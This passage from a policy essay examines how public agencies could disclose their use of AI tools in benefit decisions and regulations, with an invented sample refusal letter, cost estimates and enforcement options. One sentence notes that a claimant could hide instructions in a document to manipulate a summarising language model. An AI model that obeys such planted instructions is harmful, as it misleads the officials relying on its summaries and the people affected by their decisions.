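Because of the exemption, a label in effect means that AI wrote or altered the text and nobody properly checked it. Few agencies will want to publish such a label, so they have a reason to review their texts, which may protect readers better than a label would. But readers can't tell whether an unlabelled text was produced without AI, was carefully reviewed or should have been labelled. If the European rule had applied in Kingsland and an expert had checked everything the city published about the data centre ordinance, the councillors could still have voted without knowing that ChatGPT had largely written the ordinance.

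### Objections to disclosure

Labels may lose their meaning once AI helps with nearly everything. If 95 of every 100 official letters contain the same sentence about AI, readers will learn almost nothing from it and soon skip it. Kovalchuk (2026) similarly argues in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that Article 50 can improve transparency but can't by itself deal with the wider threats to European democracies. These are good arguments against relying on a bare label, especially since labels can reduce trust, but they are weaker against a specific notice. "A model ranked you 41st of 300, and nobody read your application" would matter to an applicant even if every employer used such a model.

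Disclosing details can also help people cheat. OMB lists deliberate manipulation among the risks of using AI. If Marta's agency announced that it checks anyone whose hours vary by more than 25%, a dishonest claimant could report hours that vary by 24%. Someone who knew that an agency used a language model to summarise files could hide instructions to the model in a document.

Agencies can reasonably keep exact cut-offs and security measures out of public registers and let auditors see them. They have much less reason to hide that a system exists or what kinds of data it uses. Secrecy also matters less if staff check the hours people report against their payslips. Still, an agency may sometimes have to choose between explaining a rule well and keeping it secret. The EU's Court of Justice suggested explaining a result by showing how different data would have changed it, but this could reveal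 a cut-off to one person, and claimants can compare letters.

A notice should name the AI product and state what the agency used it for and what staff checked. Vendors may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but a notice can omit any valuable secrets they may well have in a model's weights or training methods. OAIC notes that Australia's new duty does not extend to commercially confidential information about automated systems. Agencies can also produce useful evidence without a vendor's secrets. When an agency can't see a vendor's code or data, OMB tells it to test a high-impact system in other ways, such as by querying it and observing the answers. The agency could then publish the error rate, unless its contract forbids this.

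Disclosure paperwork would also probably take much less time than the AI saves. If a summary tool saves 23 minutes per case, as the Home Office estimated for its own, an agency that uses it on 10,000 cases saves about 3,800 hours. A register entry takes perhaps five hours to write, and software can add a standard notice to each letter. If 2% of people then ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews will take 100 hours. If 20% ask, they will take 1,000. Sending every claimant the summary to correct before the decision would take more time.

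Finally, officials may use disclosure to blame the machine. A letter stating that "the system identified a discrepancy" gives Marta nobody to question. Judges have rejected this excuse, but most claimants never see a judge. It helps if the caseworker writes "I refused your claim" and signs the letter. Naming only the caseworker could be unfair if managers allow ninety seconds per file, so the notice should also name the official responsible for the tool.

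### What a useful notice contains

Taken together, the existing laws and proposals ask for five pieces of information:

- What the AI did. French law and Public Law Project's proposal both ask for this, and "summarised your documents" tells a person far more than "assisted".
- Which product and version the agency used. Public Citizen wants agencies to name the AI. The version matters because the vendor may have changed the model by the time of an appeal.
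- What a person checked. Governing for Impact put this question to the Office of Personnel Management. A vague assurance of "human oversight" does not answer it.
- How the output affected the outcome. A trust framework that OAIC cites recommends considering how the person could understand the rules, the evidence and how these led to the decision.
- How to contest the decision. M-25-21 calls for timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

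OAIC warns that too much detail can make a disclosure harder to understand, so the notice has to be short. This invented one would accompany Marta's refusal:

A notice refusing housing benefit could read: "I am Eva Lind, the caseworker who refused your claim for housing benefit. I used two AI tools while I worked on it. CaseBrief 3.1 reduced your 60 pages of documents to one page, which I enclose. I checked the amount of pay on that page against your March payslip, but I did not read your other documents. IncomeScore 2.4 estimated an 80% chance that you had reported too little income, mainly because your hours change a lot from month to month. I looked at your claim more closely because of this estimate, but it was not a reason for the refusal. I refused your claim because you earned €1,250 in the four weeks covered by your March payslip, and the limit for four weeks is €1,100. If anything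 here is wrong, you can ask us for a review by 15 January. A caseworker who has not seen the estimate will read all your documents and can change the decision. You can also appeal to the tribunal by 29 January, whether or not you ask for a review. Jon Park, head of claims, is responsible for both tools, which are entries 212 and 340 in the public register."

Marta can now see the mistake. Her March payslip covered five weeks, so she earned €250 a week, or €1,000 in four weeks, which is under the limit. She could not have found it from a sentence saying that AI may have contributed to the decision.

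Marta can't judge how much checking her claim received without Eva's admission that she did not read the other documents. The agency would probably want to delete that admission more than any other part of the disclosure, but if managers find it embarrassing, they can give caseworkers time to read the file. Software could fill in the product names and register numbers, and Eva would write only what she checked and why she refused the claim.

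A notice about the regulation would need different information, because commenters want to test the evidence rather than correct their own data. The agency could add a paragraph to the preamble that names the tool, identifies the parts of the text the tool drafted, and links to the prompts, the outputs and the results of staff checks.

### Enforcing the duty

A legislature can make a decision void if the agency fails to disclose its use of AI, as France does for solely automated decisions. This gives the agency a strong reason to comply and can win the person a fresh decision. But if the agency had granted Marta's claim and forgotten the notice, the rule meant to protect her could take away her benefit. It would be safer to void a decision only when the affected person asks. Voiding a regulation could disrupt the plans of everyone who had relied on it. The remedy also doesn't help people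 who never find out that the agency used AI.

Auditors can find uses of AI that outsiders can't, as GAO did at the IRS, but their findings need consequences. OMB requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system that does not meet its minimum safeguards. This is a serious threat to an agency that depends on the system, but the agency's own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards. The agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it. The safeguards also do not include notice to individuals.

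Financial penalties can apply without a complaint. Neely (2026) reports in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* that an Australian organisation whose privacy policy lacks required content can face penalties of up to A$66,000, even if nobody has been harmed. Neely also reports that the regulator reviewed about 60 organisations in 2026, in sectors such as pharmacies and car rental, and found that a significant proportion did not comply with privacy policy rules. On 3 December, OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers. These notices cannot have enforced the duty to disclose automated decisions, because that duty starts on 10 December.

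Under the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of Article 50 can complain to the authorities. Companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the maximum for EU institutions is €750,000. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. A fine is likely to deter a ministry less than a company, because taxpayers usually pay it rather than the officials who left out the notice.

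Voiding, audits and penalties all work better if agencies keep their prompts and outputs. Storage is cheap, since a million prompt-and-answer pairs of 2,000 words each would take up about 12 gigabytes, less than most phones hold. Privacy is a bigger concern because the records may contain asylum interviews or medical histories. An agency could restrict access to the records and delete them once the time for appeals and audits has passed. It should also record the model's version and standing instructions, because the vendor may withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the test.

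An agency with something to hide might deliberately lose the records. A legislature could discourage this by letting courts presume that AI supplied the grounds for a decision when the agency can't produce them.
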